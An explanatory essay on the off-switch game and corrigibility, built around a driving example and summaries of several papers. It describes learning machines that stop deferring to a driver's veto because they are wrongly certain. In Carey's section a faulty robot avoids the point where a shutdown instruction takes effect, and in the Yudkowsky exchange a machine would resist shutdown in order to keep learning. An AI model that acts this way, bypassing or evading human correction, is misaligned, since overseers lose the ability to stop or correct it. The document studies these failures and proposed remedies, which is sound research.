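Suppose the learner has watched the driver on the four-route menu, starting from a flat prior, and now proposes the fast road past the school. If the driver vetoes this, the car takes the slow road that avoids the school. The learner records only speed, so U is simply the speed weight, and its estimate is +1. After 10 choices the standard deviation is 0.713, and the gain from accepting a veto is

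0.713 × 0.1493 − 1 × 0.0804 = 0.026.

After 100 choices, the standard deviation is 0.226 and the gain is about 0.0000002. But the true value of the action is −1, so a veto would leave the driver better off by 1 on every such trip.

The learner still prefers to wait, by a tiny margin, if a veto carries no penalty. If each question carries a penalty of 0.01 for the driver's attention, the learner stops asking after about 15 choices. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove the off-switch result again for a robot that learns a flexible utility function from a person's choices. They also show that once communication carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a person who makes no mistakes. They note that their conclusions about certainty hold whether or not the certain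 robot is right.

The learner always scores the two fast roads equally, so even on the first trip it expects to gain nothing from letting a person veto one in favor of the other.

The formula applies equally to good and bad proposals. On the two-route menu, the learner that wrongly rejects a new fast road avoiding the school also assigns almost no expected value to asking about it.

### Careless vetoes and private information

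People also press the wrong button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. For a person who sometimes errs, and a normal belief about U, they derive

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(the person overrides the robot's best guess).

The slope π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises. If vetoes were random, the slope would be zero and the robot would only lose by waiting.

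Suppose the learner assumes that the driver vetoes as carelessly as he chooses routes, with a rationality coefficient of 1. After 10 choices, the gain from asking is 0.095 − 0.289 = −0.19, so the learner goes ahead without asking. At an estimate of +1, the gain is positive only if the standard deviation is above about 1.4, which is true only for the first two or three trips. Yet letting this driver veto would still be worth 0.73 on average, because he would stop the car 73% of the time.

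The driver's objections would not quickly change the estimate either. The learner treats each veto of a fast road as another choice of a slow one. After 73 fast trips in 100, the driver would have to veto a fast road 47 times in a row before the estimated speed weight fell below zero. That estimate would be wrong, because the learner would then also avoid the fast road that the driver likes best.

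Even a machine with a correct model may not defer to a person who never errs if each knows something the other does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) gives the example of an assistant that deletes files. Only the user knows which of two operating systems is running, and only the assistant knows which one the deletion code is suited to.

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
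|---|---|---|
| Old system running | +3 | −5 |
| New system running | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the user's best reply is to allow the code only on the new system, which gives an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about the other kind. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. Their assistant has a good reason to bypass the user, whereas the learner in the school example bypasses the driver because it wrongly believes that the driver has nothing to tell it.

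### Obedience with missing and surplus features

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) measures how missing features affect a robot that learns from orders. In each round, the person orders one of 10 actions, whose features are drawn at random. The person's reward depends on 10 features, and the orders are sometimes mistaken. The robot estimates the feature weights from all the orders so far, then takes the action that its estimate ranks highest, even if the person ordered a different one.

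Milli and colleagues proved that, given the right features, a robot that acts on the posterior mean does at least as well on average as one that follows every order, and better if the person is imperfect. A robot with missing features, however, obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot with surplus features obeyed more than it would have with the right features, but still did better than the blindly obedient one. They conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features, although surplus features also add noise to the estimates.

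Much of this is due to geometry. The robot can follow an order only if some set of weights makes the ordered action the best one available. With one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best, so the robot would refuse 8 of the 10 possible orders whatever it had learned. With 10 features and 10 randomly drawn actions, each action is the best under some set of weights.

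Milli and colleagues turned this into a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, 10 rounds in their experiment. For each order, it also computes what it would have done had that been the first order it ever received. If it would have disobeyed more than a small share of them, it infers that its features are probably wrong and obeys from then on. This robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

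The test depends on the robot estimating its reward weights by maximum likelihood. After a single order, scaling up any weights that make the ordered action best raises the likelihood. A robot with a high limit on the size of its weights therefore follows every first order that its features can explain, so a refusal indicates that its features cannot explain the order.

A robot that uses the full posterior may refuse an order because of its prior, even when no feature is missing. Suppose its prior for the speed weight has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the driver's first order is to take the slow road. The estimate falls only to about 0.8, so the robot takes the fast road, although a negative speed weight would explain the order. Its refusal is therefore not evidence of a missing feature. Milli and colleagues did not find a comparably simple test for the Bayesian robot, which is optimal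 when its model is correct, so it is harder to check whether that robot's model is wrong.

The test would detect a missing feature if the driver ordered the middle of three speeds, because no speed weight makes that road the best. On the four-route menu, it would not detect that the school feature is missing. A positive speed weight makes both fast roads equally good, and if the robot settles ties in favour of the order, it follows every first order the driver gives.

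*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a more general failure of the test. A robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the robot performs the bad one whenever it chooses that action. The robot predicts every order perfectly during the initial period, then does the wrong thing indefinitely. A learner that records both fast roads only as "fast" likewise passes the test and may then drive past the school every day.

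### Errors that the machine cannot doubt

Carey's main objection is that the off-switch theorem assumes the robot has the correct posterior. In one of his examples, an action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. A safe alternative is worth 1. With probability 10%, a programming error gives the robot the formula 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but its formula values the action at 2 or more either way, so no instruction can change its decision. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50. These cases contribute an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person could gain from all the others.

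Adding a shutdown instruction does not help if the robot treats it only as evidence about θ. If the designer instead programs the robot to shut down whenever someone tells it to, the person's expected gain is 0.9. But a faulty robot that can avoid the place where the instruction takes effect will do so, and the losses return.

The robot in this example is uncertain about one number but certain about the formula that contains it. Similarly, the speed-only learner is unsure how much the driver values speed but certain that nothing else matters. Carey points out that the theorem would protect people in practice only if the system were uncertain about everything that could possibly matter.

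### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that deference based on uncertainty ends when learning ends, even if nothing is wrong with the model. Instead of letting people switch it off, a machine that wants to know what they value can do better by staying on, learning all it can from their behaviour, and then acting on the result. A machine that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown even while it is still learning. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a machine that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only of the colour. The machine needs people only until it has learned their favourite colour.

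The school example shows when the end of deference does harm. The table compares the speed-only learner with one that also records the school, when each considers the fast road past it. The second learner's estimate for this road is −1, which is correct. Both learners assume that a veto is free and never mistaken. (The normal approximation is rough for 10 choices.)

| Learner | Choices observed | Gain it expects from asking | Actual gain from asking |
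|---|---|---|---|
| Records speed only | 10 | 0.026 | 1 |
| Records speed only | 100 | 0.0000002 | 1 |
| Records speed and the school | 10 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Records speed and the school | 100 | 0.0005 | 0 |

Both learners become certain enough about the reward that they no longer have a reason to ask a person. This does no harm for the learner that records the school, because it has learned to avoid the road by the school. The speed-only learner still needs correcting, but it loses its reason to ask sooner because it has one weight to estimate instead of two.

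Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, replied to Yudkowsky in the same exchange that a machine becomes certain of a terrible objective only if its prior gave the true one zero probability. He added that a machine whose final objective differed from the true one by 0.1% would still serve people far better than they could serve themselves. Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule anyone currently knows how to state would end up far from human values after all the updating. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* identifies the main disagreement as whether a machine can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

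Leaving schools off the feature list creates such a model on a small scale, without an absurd prior about paperclips. Russell's point about small errors does hold for the driver. If the school's weight were −0.2 instead of −2, the fast road past it would be worth 0.8 more than the slow one, and the speed-only learner would be right to choose the fast road. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much the missing features matter, which the learner cannot estimate from its own posterior.

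### Making the machine less certain

A comment on Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022) lists three standard remedies for a wrong model: using flexible models that do not fix the form of the reward in advance, tempering the likelihood, and including many different models. Tempering helps least, because even when it makes 100 choices count as 10, the expected gain from a veto only goes back up to 0.026, and it stays at zero when the choice is between the two fast roads.

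A flexible model that gives every road its own reward does better if the records identify each road. After 100 choices, the learner estimates that the fast road past the school is worth 1 less than the slow clear one, with a standard deviation of 0.40, and it no longer proposes the school road. If a new road opens and the learner's belief about that road's value is standard normal, the expected gain from asking is 0.40. However, the learner has to ask about every new road, because it has learned nothing about schools in general.

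Even if the true reward function is among those the machine considers, a person cannot always correct the machine. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the shape the person wants needs a block at the side, while the other shape could take one at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. The person is then twice as likely to place a block at the side if they want the first of these shapes, so seeing that move raises the robot's probability for the wanted shape from b to at most 2b/(1 + b). If b is below one third, the new probability is below one half, and the robot completes the wrong shape whatever the person does.

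Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by having the robot assume that the person chose the move for what it would communicate. Placing the block at the side then identifies the shape the person wants at once, provided that shape is one of the robot's candidates. A driver who turns away from the school to make a point would send a clear message, but the speed-only learner could interpret it only as a message about speed.

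Another reply is to keep some probability on reasons the designer has not listed. Suppose the learner has watched 100 choices and is considering a new fast road that passes a school. It assigns 95% probability to its usual estimate and 5% to the possibility that something unlisted determines the road's value, in which case the value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. If vetoes are reliable, the expected gain from asking is 0.04, which exceeds a penalty of 0.01 for asking. More trips on the old roads don't reduce this gain, because they provide no evidence about the new road.

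Such a learner also responds much faster when the driver objects. Even if it assumes that the driver is as careless when vetoing as when choosing routes, three vetoes in a row make its estimate for the new road negative, while the learner that allows for no unlisted features needs 47. With an initial probability of 0.1% instead of 5%, it would need six or seven vetoes.

This is the most promising of the changes to the posterior, but the learner's caution comes from numbers the designer made up. The learner still has no feature for schools, so the driver has to object to each new school road separately. If the learner assumes the driver vetoes that carelessly, it will not ask, so it learns from objections only if the driver can intervene unasked.

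### Deference that does not depend on the posterior

Carey suggests a small shutdown module, simple enough for someone to verify, that works even if the prior and the reward function are wrong. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove or avoid it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to change any starting goal so that the machine accepts updates, whereas the off-switch result requires a machine that already tries to maximise the person's reward.

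Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks five objectives: waiting for the person's decision, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects, and doing the task. The weights ensure that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait. In the paper's single-round game, the machine always waits, whatever it believes about the reward and however often the person errs. Benavoli and colleagues also give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task.

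This is an improvement for the driver, because the car waits before taking the school road after 10 choices and after a million, and each veto avoids a loss of 1. If each question causes a loss of 0.01, asking every time is worthwhile as long as more than one proposal in 100 is as bad as this one. Asking is harder to justify when decisions are frequent and minor. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks permission before it picks up a mug or touches a cushion, and they doubt that anyone would want it.

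Nayebi also proved that a machine can meet the conditions for deference and still leave people worse off. People are guaranteed to benefit only if the person in charge switches the machine off whenever the action looks worse than shutdown, given what that person can see and what the machine has said. A missing feature can undermine this guarantee too. Nayebi's rule about truth covers statements in a fixed language, and the speed-only learner's language has no word for schools. The learner can truthfully say that it is about to take a fast road. A driver who assumes it means his usual road will approve, and the car may then go past the school. The driver would need to see the route on a map that also shows what the learner does not record.
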